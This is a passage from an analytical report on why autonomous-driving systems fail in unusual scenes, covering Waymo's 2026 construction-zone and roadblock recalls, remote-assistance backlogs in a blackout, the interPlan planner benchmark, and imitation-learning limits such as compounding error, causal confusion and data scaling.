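The recall filing can't show how much of the trouble lay in perception, but a controlled study gives some idea of how hard work zones are to perceive. In *ROADWork* (2025), Anurag Ghosh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University assembled a dataset of work-zone images and videos and tested existing vision models on it. General-purpose models that do well on ordinary images did badly, including "open-vocabulary" detectors, which are meant to find any object a user names. Further training on the new dataset raised the detectors' average precision by 32.2 points. Average precision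 is a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds objects that are there and falls when it reports ones that aren't.

Much of the weakness therefore came from missing data, and developers could reduce it by collecting more. Schmidt and colleagues' definition fits this case well, since the scenes were difficult partly because the models had seen few of them. The result doesn't transfer directly to Waymo, whose cars also use lidar and radar and whose training data probably include many cones.

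Finding the cones is also only part of the task. A slanting line of cones across a lane tells drivers to leave it, while the same cones along the lane's edge tell them to stay in it. To tell the difference, a system has to treat separate objects as one line and work out which side of it is closed. Ghosh and colleagues therefore also had models predict where a car should drive, and the predictions improved when the models could use information about the work-zone objects. (Experiments with simulated construction sites, in the next section, test planners on this step directly.)

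### Eleven more entries in the autumn

Closed-lane incidents continued after the June software. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the November filing, reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, to reduce their exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed for construction, according to *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, Boursorama's French version of a Reuters report.

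| Waymo's measure | When | Entries that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Operational mitigations | After 19 April | 7 on 18 May |
| New software | 16–29 June | 8 from 1 October to 6 November |
| Narrower operating conditions | 6 November | 3 on 9 November |

Any of the measures may have lowered the rate of entries per mile, but the table can't show whether they did, because Waymo has not published the freeway mileage needed to calculate that rate. The gap between late June and October may mean that the new software worked well for three months, or only that Waymo started counting on 1 October.

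Twelve of the 13 spring entries happened on two days, and at Burlingame three cars entered the same closure. As with the school buses, the cars share their software's faults, so those that approach the same cones from the same lane are likely to make the same mistake. The first car to find a closure could report it to the rest of the fleet within seconds, but at Burlingame either no such warning reached the later cars in time or it did not stop them.

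### A police roadblock with no cones

On 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that debris could be cleared ahead. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes this manoeuvre, called a rolling roadblock or traffic break: one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody can pass and a gap opens in front of them. A Waymo tried to get past and, Rivers writes, drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked that too. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that an officer steered a cruiser into its path, and that the Highway Patrol said the Waymo ultimately complied and stayed back with the traffic.

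In a rolling roadblock, police close a road without signs or cones, and drivers have to recognise the closure from how the patrol cars move. Hogan, a motoring journalist, had never heard of the practice when he moved to California, and it confused him the first time he saw it. But he could see police swerving in front of him with their lights on, so he guessed what they wanted, slowed down and stayed behind them. One driver's recollection doesn't establish how drivers in general behave, but it does show that a person may be able to handle the situation without having learned a rule for it.

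A planner that treats other vehicles mainly as things to avoid may move away from a cruiser weaving between lanes and select an empty shoulder as the safest way past. It would then be ranking hazard avoidance above obeying a closure, the same fault as in the June filing. Waymo has not confirmed this explanation.

The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles, but according to the filing, this improvement applied "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone." There was no construction zone on Interstate 280, so if the software worked as the filing describes, the improvement would not have applied to a police car clearing debris. The developers had fixed the response in construction zones, where it had gone wrong before, but the next failure happened in a slightly different setting.

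### California's ban and the second freeway recall

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's cars from all California freeways on 11 November. It cited the Burlingame closure and the rolling roadblock, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The DMV called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The ban became public on 17 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

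Waymo filed its second freeway recall on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet, and includes the sixth-generation system as well as the fifth-generation one recalled in June. Waymo had no technical fix ready, so it excluded the difficult setting, as it had with the floods in the spring. It continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV will consider lifting its ban once Waymo provides evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

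Waymo responded that nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and that its cars have 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. It also cited a June statement in which it called such problems largely isolated incidents. That statement was a response to a CNN analysis that had found hundreds of cases of robotaxis allegedly making dangerous manoeuvres, some of them at emergency road closures, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Twelve entries in two days don't look isolated, though they may be a tiny fraction of Waymo's freeway trips.

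Even if the crash statistic is right, it doesn't measure what the DMV was asking about. A car that drives through a work zone and hits nobody adds nothing to the crash count, even though it puts people at risk who are on foot in a lane they believe is closed. The 11 harmless entries in the autumn aren't much reassurance either. If one entry in ten led to a collision, and the entries were independent, the chance of 11 in a row without a collision would still be 0.9¹¹, or about 31%. The record is therefore compatible with both very safe behaviour inside work zones and a risk that no highway authority would accept.

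### The officer behind the traffic

Waymo's other November recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. The most detailed account comes from AutoSpies, a car-news site that summarised the filing. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car. The intersection looked clear, so the Waymo moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Reuters' shorter report, in The Straits Times, also describes the car following the officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer.

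The car had therefore done what sounds hardest. It had identified a person in the road as someone with authority over traffic, interpreted the gesture, and applied it to itself. But it lost track of the person when a lorry passed in front of them, whereas a small child can remember that a person hidden from view still exists.

Developers have to build or train this kind of memory into a driving system. A system that chooses its action from the current sensor data alone will follow an officer's instruction only while the officer is in view. A system that also uses the last few seconds of data will do better, but it loses the instruction once those seconds have passed. The dependable solution is to store the instruction as a fact, such as "an officer has told this car to wait", until something cancels it.

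The theory for this is simple. An observation is evidence that an order has ended only if it would be less likely with the order still in force. A passing lorry hides the officer equally well in both cases, so the missing view of the officer should not change the system's belief at all. Only time should, because the officer might have changed the signal while hidden. Suppose officers change their signals every 30 seconds on average, at random moments, and the car was 99% sure of the order when it lost sight of the officer. After t seconds, the probability that the original order has stood throughout is

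0.99 × e^(−t/30).

After three seconds this is about 90%, and after half a minute it is still 36%. Even 36% is far too high for the car to move, because a wrong guess could cause a crash, while waiting only delays the car by a few seconds.

The cars passing in front of the Waymo may even have been evidence that it was still supposed to wait, because an officer who lets the cross-street go normally holds back everyone else. The apparently empty intersection was much weaker evidence for going than it seemed, because a large obstruction hid the part that mattered. Police direct traffic by hand partly because they can see, or arrange with one another, things that a driver can't. An order to stop is therefore also information about hidden traffic, which a car needs most when its own view is poor.

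To use a stored order, the system has to distinguish an officer who is hidden from one who has left. It can record where the officer last stood and check whether something blocks its sensors' view of that spot. If the view is clear and nobody is there, the officer has moved. The system also needs a list of events that end the order, such as a wave from the same officer or from a colleague who has taken over, and that list should not include the intersection looking empty.

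A stored order can cause trouble too. If the officer gets back into a patrol car while a bus is passing, the Waymo may wait for a signal that never comes, with a line of drivers behind it. Developers would probably set a time limit, after which the car asks remote assistance. The remote agent sees the scene through the same cameras, though, and may have no better view of the officer. (In Austin, an agent with a school bus in view still gave the wrong answer.)

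Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. Published accounts report that the update improves the response to manual commands but don't explain how. They also don't specify whether the old software failed to store the officer's signal, discarded it too soon, or kept it but let the clear intersection override it. The last possibility would resemble the 2025 school bus fault, in which a car stopped correctly and another part of the system then prompted it to go.

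### San Francisco without traffic lights

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut electricity to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark along major streets. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and then takes turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company designed its cars to follow this rule and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

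The cars could also send requests to remote assistance to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and says they worked well in smaller outages. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed. Waymo eventually suspended service and directed its cars to pull over and park.

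SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes the consequences in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing. People had to retrieve Waymo vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three vehicles got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City officials also complained that Waymo had taken almost an hour to respond in one case.

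The same summary states that "over 1500" robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. It doesn't specify how long a car had to stand still to count as stalled, or whether repeat stalls by the same car were counted separately. The number seems too high for separate cars. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), an NHTSA notice from the following month, estimates that 3,067 vehicles nationwide had Waymo's fifth-generation system. If the 1,500 were all different cars, about half of that fleet would have stalled in one city, although Waymo also operated in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

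The figure more plausibly counts stalls. In that case there was about one stall for every five successful crossings, although some stalls happened away from intersections, and a car that stalled and then crossed may appear in both totals. Most stalls must also have ended without a retrieval, since the 63 retrievals equal only about 4% of the 1,500 stalls. The ambulance was still late, but the usual failure that day seems to have been a long wait rather than a car that had to be retrieved.

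### Why a check that works for one car fails for hundreds

A small calculation shows how the waiting could arise. All the numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car.

Suppose 300 robotaxis are driving in the affected area and ten people answer their requests for help. Each answer takes 30 seconds, so the staff can handle 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends about one request an hour. The staff therefore receive about five requests a minute and are idle three-quarters of the time.

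When the traffic lights go out, each car reaches a dark signal every two minutes and requests confirmation at one in five, or once every ten minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, the cars would send 30 requests a minute, ten more than the staff can answer, so a backlog forms.

The backlog doesn't grow for ever, because a car that is waiting isn't driving and so doesn't reach any new signals. It levels off when the cars still moving produce exactly as many requests as the staff can handle. If m cars are moving, then

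m / 10 = 20, so m = 200.

The other 100 cars are standing still at any moment. The staff answer 20 requests a minute, so each car waits 100 / 20 = 5 minutes.

| Situation | Requests per minute if nobody waited | Answers possible per minute | Cars standing still | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 300 cars | 5 | 20 | 2 or 3 | 30 seconds |
| Small outage, 60 cars | 6 | 20 | 3 | 30 seconds |
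| Large outage, 300 cars | 30 | 20 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| Large outage, each answer takes a minute | 30 | 10 | 200 | 20 minutes |
| Large outage, cars ask half as often | 15 | 20 | About 8 | Just over 30 seconds |

The staff can keep up with about 200 cars, and beyond that each extra car adds, on average, one more car stopped in the road. Small outages give hardly any sign of this limit, so a company could handle dozens of them without a delay and reasonably conclude that its procedure was sound, as Waymo seems to have done.

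The fourth row shows the effect of scenes that are harder to judge. In a traffic jam, with police waving some cars through and pedestrians crossing anywhere, an agent might well need a minute instead of 30 seconds. Doubling the time per answer doubles the number of standing cars and makes each wait four times as long.

The calculation also holds only if every answer gets a car moving. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, noticed that some robotaxis in pictures from the blackout were blocking others (Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). Telling the second car in a row that it may go achieves nothing while the first is still waiting. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they will spend some time on cars that can't move, and those cars may have to send another request later. Smith speculated that poor sorting and assignment of requests could cause longer delays than the staff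 shortage alone. He also considered failed wireless links and cars rejecting advice as possible causes. Waymo's later account supports the idea of a backlog, and the company told the March hearing that it had since created a triage-type system for operational problems.

Human drivers had no such bottleneck, because each decided alone when to cross, so more cars also meant more people making decisions. They didn't cope perfectly, since police had to take over some intersections and the city advised people to stay at home. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of dead lights. That is plausible, but the company has an interest in saying so and hasn't published a measurement of how much its own cars contributed.

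To handle the 300 cars in the example, the company could hire five more people, raising capacity to 30 answers a minute, or have the cars request help less often, as in the last row of the table. Waymo mainly chose the second approach and began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. This makes sense because most of the requests that day were presumably versions of one question. When a car detects a single dark signal, its cameras may have missed a light. Information that the whole district has lost power makes that much less likely, so the car has much less need to request help.

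The drawback is that the cars now depend on shared information. A wrong answer from a remote agent normally sends one car into an intersection, but a wrong outage map could affect every car in the district, for example by listing signals as dark after their power has come back. The cars would then have to rely on their own cameras over the map, just as a car at a work zone has to follow the cones over the painted lines.

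Staff will sometimes fall behind whatever the company does, so it also matters what a car does while it waits. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable state, usually a stop, that an automated vehicle should reach when it can't continue its trip. Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard definition needs a minimum requirement. He suggests that a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs at level 3 of the industry's automation scale, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the system has to cope without one. On 20 December Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, but only after the queue had formed. In the example, a car that moved to the kerb before sending its question would still have waited five minutes, but an ambulance could have driven past it.

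## Planners trained on ordinary traffic, tested on altered scenes

Researchers can use a simulator to test directly how well a learned planner handles scenes that differ slightly from its training data, a question the robotaxi incidents can't settle. They take a recorded street scene, add a few cones or a parked car, and check whether planners that do well on ordinary recordings can still get through.

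Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment on eight planners in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* Their benchmark, interPlan, alters scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of real driving logs with its own simulator. The test is closed-loop, meaning the planner's actions change the situations it faces next. The planners receive a map and the positions of surrounding objects instead of camera images, so perception errors can't explain the failures.

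### Eighty altered scenes

The benchmark has 80 scenes, ten of each of eight types. In five types, something is in the way: a construction zone, a crash, a jaywalking pedestrian, a parked vehicle that the car can edge around, or a parked vehicle that it can pass only by using the oncoming lane. In the other three, the car must change lanes to reach its destination, in light, medium or heavy traffic. Some of the surrounding drivers brake as soon as the car starts to enter their lane, and others react only once it has fully merged. The researchers built these scenes by hand because the low-scoring scenes they found in the logs were mostly simulator faults or routine driving. The learned planners were trained on ordinary nuPlan recordings and were not retrained for the test.

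The simulator scores the car from 0 to 100 in each scene, using a weighted average of progress, comfort, obedience to the speed limit and the time left before a possible collision. Hallgarten and colleagues added the share of required lane changes that the car completed. A car scores 0, whatever its average, if it causes a collision, leaves the drivable area or never gets past the obstacle, even if it stops safely behind the cones. The researchers switched off the penalty for driving on the wrong side of the road in the crash and overtaking scenes, where the car has to do this to get through.

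The ordinary scenes come from Val14, a standard nuPlan test set that has 1,118 scenes according to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025). The last column below averages the published scores for the five scene types with something in the way.

| Planner | Method | Ordinary scenes | Altered scenes | Altered scenes without lane-change types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanDriver | Learned | 50 | 4 | 0 |
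| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 10 | 0 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 | 10 |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 | 18 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 25 | 23 |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 31 | 13 |
| IDM+MOBIL | Rules | 75 | 31 | 17 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 | 30 |

Every planner lost more than half its score. GameFormer fell furthest, from 75 to 11, but its starting score is uncertain. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports only 9 for GameFormer on the ordinary scenes with reactive traffic, although the paper's scores for PDM-Closed, PDM-Open and IDM agree closely with the 2024 scores. The two groups may have run different versions of GameFormer. DTPP also dropped, from 73 to 25, so the overall result doesn't depend on GameFormer.

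Among the learned planners, the two with the lowest scores output a path directly, as a list of points. DTPP, which did better, instead generates a set of drivable paths and uses a learned cost function to choose among them, so even a poor choice is a path the car can drive. It was also the only planner of the eight to score above zero at the crash sites, where it once changed lanes before reaching the stationary cars. PDM-Open's score of 25 overstates its ability. It does not account for other vehicles, and it passed one parked car only because it failed to follow a curve.

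### Why the rule-based planners failed too

If unfamiliar training data were the whole problem, planners built from rules should have been immune. They failed because their rules had no way to produce the manoeuvre they needed. IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets the car's acceleration from its speed v, its desired speed v₀, the gap s to the vehicle ahead and a safe gap s*:

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²],

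where a is the maximum acceleration and δ controls how gently the car approaches its desired speed. The car follows the centre of its lane throughout. When a crashed car blocks the lane, the formula brings IDM to a safe stop behind it, and it stays there.

PDM-Closed, which won the 2023 nuPlan competition, generates several IDM-style trajectories with different speeds and small sideways offsets, simulates each briefly and follows the best one. The offsets let it edge around parked vehicles, and it scored 74 in those scenes. It can't change lanes, and it scored 0 at the crash sites. It also did worse than plain IDM with jaywalkers, 48 against 66, because it compared speeds only two seconds ahead. In two scenes, a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that two-second range. In a third, it swerved around the pedestrians at high speed instead of waiting.

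The scoring overstates how well both planners did. PDM-Closed never reached the target lane in any of the three lane-change types, but it scored 62 in each because it drove smoothly and hit nothing. Those scenes supply 23 of its 42 points. Without them, DTPP beats IDM by 18 to 13, so the claim that rules generalise better than learning rests partly on credit for staying in the original lane. The samples are also small, with only ten scenes of each type, each worth at most 1.25 points overall.

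A learned planner can lack equally basic information. PlanTF, a later imitation planner, originally took in only moving road users. More driving data would not have taught it to go around a cone, because its inputs did not include cones. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) added stationary objects such as cones and barriers to those inputs, and PlanTF's score on a set of difficult nuPlan scenes rose from 60 to 68.

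Hallgarten and colleagues report no human score, and the recorded drives can't be used to get one because the drivers never saw the altered scenes. When Nie and colleagues replayed the drivers' original paths in those scenes, the paths scored 15 out of 100 on a version of interPlan where PDM-Closed scores 70. The paths presumably went straight through the added cones.

### Scores since 2024

Hallgarten and colleagues raised the best score to 53 by having a language model choose manoeuvres for PDM-Closed to carry out. In *SAH-Drive* (2025), PDM-Closed combined with the learned planner PLUTO scored 49. Ghosh and colleagues seem to have published the highest scores, 72 for their rule-based planner, RAD, and 74 for RAD combined with a learned planner.

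| Planner | Year | Method | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 2024 | Rules | 42 |
| PDM-Closed with PLUTO | 2025 | Combined | 49 |
| LAD | 2026 | Learned | 40 |
| AWM-Planner | 2026 | Learned | 46 |
| RAD | 2026 | Rules | 72 |
| RAD-LAD | 2026 | Combined | 74 |

RAD extends PDM-Closed, which computes its possible routes only once, at the start of the scene. PDM-Closed's published code still contains the note "TODO: Find additional conditions to trigger re-planning". RAD recomputes the routes at every step, includes neighbouring lanes and the oncoming one, favours paths that end nearer the destination, and relaxes some rules when something blocks the way. It also uses a library of paths taken from recorded driving, so it isn't entirely rule-based. On ordinary scenes, it scores about the same as PDM-Closed.

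Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many scenes in these benchmarks are "hard" only because the usual planner can't change lanes. The jump from 42 to 72 supports this conclusion, but it doesn't show that rules generalise to unfamiliar scenes. The engineers knew what interPlan contains, identified the missing abilities and wrote them in, and checked RAD's components on interPlan scenes outside the benchmark. The learned planners had only ordinary recordings to learn from.

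AWM-Planner, from Nie and colleagues, got some of that practice automatically. They turned a learned model of traffic into an opponent, in which one or two of the surrounding cars behave so as to cause trouble, and then trained an existing planner against it. The planner's interPlan score rose from 41 to 46, and it improved on seven of the eight scene types. Its score is the highest for a planner that relies on learning alone, but it is only slightly above that of a 2023 planner that can't change lanes. (Nie and colleagues also report a "full" interPlan score of 59 for AWM-Planner. It belongs with the 70 for PDM-Closed on the same version, and not with the figures in the table.)

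All these rankings depend on the simulated traffic. Most of interPlan's other cars follow some version of IDM, so they are predictable and mostly cooperative. With the more realistic traffic of *nuPlan-R* (2025), rule-based planners lost their advantage and learned ones improved. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, criticise interPlan as small and handmade, and picked 1,000 crowded, interactive scenes from Waymo's public recordings instead. They compared these with 1,000 random ones, scored on their own scale:

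| Planner | Random scenes | Interactive scenes |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 64 | 24 |
| SMART (learned by imitation) | 48 | 28 |
| PPO (learned by trial and error in simulation) | 59 | 47 |

The rule-based planner lost the largest share of its score, and the one trained by trial and error lost the least. Distelzweig and colleagues warn that planners trained by trial and error adapt too closely to the traffic they practised with. Their own planner scored 60 on the interactive scenes when the other cars used the policy it had practised against, and 47 with IDM traffic. PDM-Closed dropped by a similar proportion under the same change, from 29 to 24, so some of the loss is probably because IDM traffic is harder to handle.

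### Small errors that lead off the expert's path

A planner trained by imitation can end up in unfamiliar situations even when nobody alters the scene. Its training examples show what an expert driver did in situations that the expert's own driving led to, but once the planner drives, its own actions determine which situations occur. Suppose it steers a little too far to the right and ends up 20 centimetres off centre. Experts are seldom there, so it has few examples of how to get back, and its next output may be slightly worse. It then drifts to 40 centimetres, where it has even fewer examples. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists this shift and the compounding errors it causes among the structural limits of imitation learning.

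The first small error can come from outside the network. In nuPlan, a separate controller turns the planned path into steering and braking but doesn't follow the path exactly. When Ghosh and colleagues substituted a better controller, their learned planner's score on ordinary scenes rose from 78 to 82.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let T be the number of decisions in a drive, and count a cost of at most 1 for each bad step. Let ε be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's action, measured in situations the expert visits. Then

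learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + εT².

The square comes from adding up the damage. In the worst case, a mistake at the first step spoils all T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. Each happens with probability of at most ε, so the expected damage is at most

ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2,

which is never more than εT².

Take a planner that makes ten decisions a second and departs from the expert once in 10,000 decisions.

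| Length of drive | Decisions T | Expected bad steps if each mistake stays isolated (εT) | Upper limit if mistakes compound (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 200 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 1 minute | 600 | 0.06 | 36 |
| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 0.3 | 900 |

Doubling the length of the drive doubles the expected number of isolated mistakes but quadruples the upper limit on mistakes. After about 17 minutes, the limit exceeds the number of steps in the drive and is no longer useful. Real cars usually do much better because many small errors correct themselves and recordings include some examples of drivers returning to the centre. The limit shows only that high accuracy on recorded driving can't by itself guarantee a good drive.

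Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train the network on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the network drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert supply the right action for each of them.
4. Add these examples to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

The network then has examples of how to get back from 20 centimetres off centre. If recovering from any single mistake takes at most u steps, the limit on extra bad steps falls to roughly uTε. With u = 10, or one second to recover, the limit for a one-minute drive drops from 36 bad steps to 0.6. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because ε now measures errors in the situations the learner reaches, where a low error rate is harder to achieve.

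In a racing video game, an ordinary imitation learner kept falling off the track. Recordings of more laps didn't help, because the laps looked much alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, which trains the learner on an expert's corrections to its own driving, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds. The method is awkward on public roads because the network has to make its mistakes first, and the expert has to specify how they would steer without controlling the car. Developers can instead let the network make those mistakes in a simulator, or generate artificial recovery paths back to the lane centre.

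It is hard to tell how much of interPlan's result comes from compounding error. GameFormer left the drivable area in 70% of the lane-change scenes, where the roads were unaltered, while IDM never did. This is consistent with drift away from familiar situations, but the added traffic and new destinations were unfamiliar from the start. The cones were also in the scene before the planner had made any mistake. DAgger teaches a learner to recover from situations its own actions lead to, so it would help with cones only if the developers let the learner practise on roads with cones.

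### Braking because the brake light is on

Imitation can also fail when the network copies the expert's actions for the wrong reason. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine illustrate this in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) with two networks trained on the same recordings of a driver. The first network's images show the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes, while the second's have the dashboard covered. The first network learns to brake when the light is on. This matches the recordings very well, but the light is an effect of braking, not a reason for it. When the network drives alone and a pedestrian steps out, the light is off, so the network doesn't brake.

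A planner with this fault can still score well on ordinary recordings. Suppose a one-minute recording has ten frames a second and the driver brakes once, for three seconds. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and in the first frame afterwards, when it is still on. It is right in the other 598 frames, or 99.7%, but a car that follows it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

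The dashboard is a made-up example, but de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in video games. Networks trained with the player's previous action displayed on the screen played worse than networks trained without it. They also cite a driving experiment in which a network that received information about the recent past predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't, but drove worse.

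In a real car, recent motion can predict the driver's next action, as the brake light does. A car that was braking or standing still a tenth of a second ago is probably still doing so. Codevilla and colleagues reported in 2019 that some driving models trained by imitation stopped and then failed to start again, apparently because stationary cars in the recordings nearly always stay stationary from one moment to the next. GC-PGP often stopped and got stuck in interPlan's lane-change scenes, which could have the same cause, though nobody has tested that.

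Developers often withhold past data from a driving network to keep it from learning to copy its own previous action. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that was given no past images or positions for this reason. The network did receive the car's current acceleration, however, and a strong deceleration also shows that the driver has already started to brake. A car with no memory can't keep obeying a police officer it no longer sees, so developers have to supply memory without letting the network use it for copying.

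More recordings of the same kind don't remove causal confusion, because the light and the braking occur together in all of them. Situations in which one occurs without the other do help. De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could work with different subsets of its inputs, then let it act with each subset, or consulted an expert, to find out which inputs mattered. DAgger can have the same effect. When the network approaches a pedestrian with the light off, the expert's answer is "brake", so the rule about the light no longer fits the data. Causal confusion is a special case of the shortcuts described earlier, which also occur in networks that only interpret images, such as one that guides an aircraft along a taxiway.

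### Would more data be enough?

The usual reply to these results is that the networks haven't seen enough driving. Naumann and colleagues, mostly at the chip maker Nvidia, tested this by training the same kind of network on between 16 and 8,192 hours of recordings from more than ten countries. The network takes a front-camera image, the car's motion and an instruction such as "turn", and outputs a path for the next three seconds. They measured how far the end of that path was from where the human driver went.

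More data did help. Doubling the recordings from 4,096 to 8,192 hours cut the average error from 94 to 91 centimetres, or about 2.6%. The errors fit a curve of the form

error = floor + βx^c,

where x is the number of hours, c is about −0.4, and the floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data. From this curve they estimated what further improvement would take:

| Further cut in error | Extra hours of driving |
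|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 |
| 3% | 29,000 |
| 5% | 273,000 |

According to the published curve, unlimited data would cut the error by only about 6.6%. Even these estimates may overstate the benefit of more data, because a curve fitted to the smaller datasets predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an accuracy that actually took 8,192 hours.

A large operator could record 273,000 hours of driving quickly. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in late 2025, or 100,000 hours at an average of 20 mph, so it would need less than three weeks. But the recordings would mostly show the software's own driving, and a network trained to imitate them would also learn the software's faults.

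The error floor depends on the network, and a better network can lower the error without new data. A network with a larger image-processing part matched the 8,192-hour result with about 3,000 hours. The saving was largest for lane changes, which needed only 1,815 hours. Any argument that scale will solve the problem should therefore include larger models as well as more recordings.

Performance improved more slowly overall on rare manoeuvres. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of the recordings, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%. The fitted curve for lane changes was flatter than the one for lane keeping and had a higher floor. According to these curves, unlimited data would remove at most 36% of the lane-change error that remained after 16 hours of training, compared with 45% for lane keeping. With all the data, the error was 1.54 metres on lane changes and 0.88 metres on lane keeping. But the gap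 wasn't widening by the end, as the last doubling of the data reduced both errors by about 2.5%, and the error on turns by 3.5%.

Lane changes are also not very rare. They make up 3% of the full dataset, or nearly 250 hours. If drivers came across a fresh crash site once in 2,000 hours, the dataset would contain about four, and doubling it with randomly sampled driving would add about four more. Naumann and colleagues didn't measure performance on such scenes, so their curves can't be extended to interPlan's cones and crashes.

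Prediction errors were also a poor guide to driving performance. Naumann and colleagues put their networks in control of a simulated car on two nearly empty highways, where it mainly had to stay in its lane. The distance between failures grew until the network had 256 hours of training data, then levelled off at about one kilometre. Thirty-two times as much data produced no clear further gain. They attribute this partly to the car drifting away from the situations the expert encountered. The difference between real and simulated images may also contribute, although varying the training images to reduce it didn't help. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) likewise found steady improvement with more data in open-loop tests, which only compare the network's output with a recording, but not in closed-loop tests.

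The evidence is mixed. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Baniodeh and colleagues that found closer agreement between open-loop and closed-loop results. Even so, closeness to an expert's path can be misleading in unusual scenes. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), Sun, Zheng and colleagues had people compare planned paths with an expert driver's in 151 difficult scenes and note any new threat the planner introduced. Their rebuilt version of the planner Poutine stayed closer to the expert's path on average than another planner, RAP, but it introduced a threat in 65% of scenes, against RAP's 51%. Threats included low-quality driving as well as danger. For collision risks alone, the figures were 17% for Poutine and 9% for RAP.

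The kind of data seems to matter more than the amount. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* summarises an earlier finding that adding rare scenarios works better than adding the same amount of randomly chosen driving. Consistent with this, extra training on construction zones greatly improved the detection of work-zone objects in the ROADWork study. Xu and colleagues propose ranking scenes for training by how dangerous they are, how uncertain the model is about them and how much they differ from the existing data, and updating the ranking as the model improves. Uncertainty is the least reliable of these criteria, because a network that relies on a shortcut may be confident about the scenes it gets wrong.

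## A neural network that steers aircraft along a runway

TaxiNet is a simple Boeing prototype that uses images from one camera to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a runway. It is not meant for deployment, and the studies described here tested it in a flight simulator or on stored images. Outside researchers could run it thousands of times, change one condition at a time, and replace its parts, so they could often find out why it failed.

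The camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. From each image, a neural network estimates how many metres the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline and how many degrees its nose points away from that line. A hand-written controller turns these two estimates into a steering angle.

### Four thousand simulated runs

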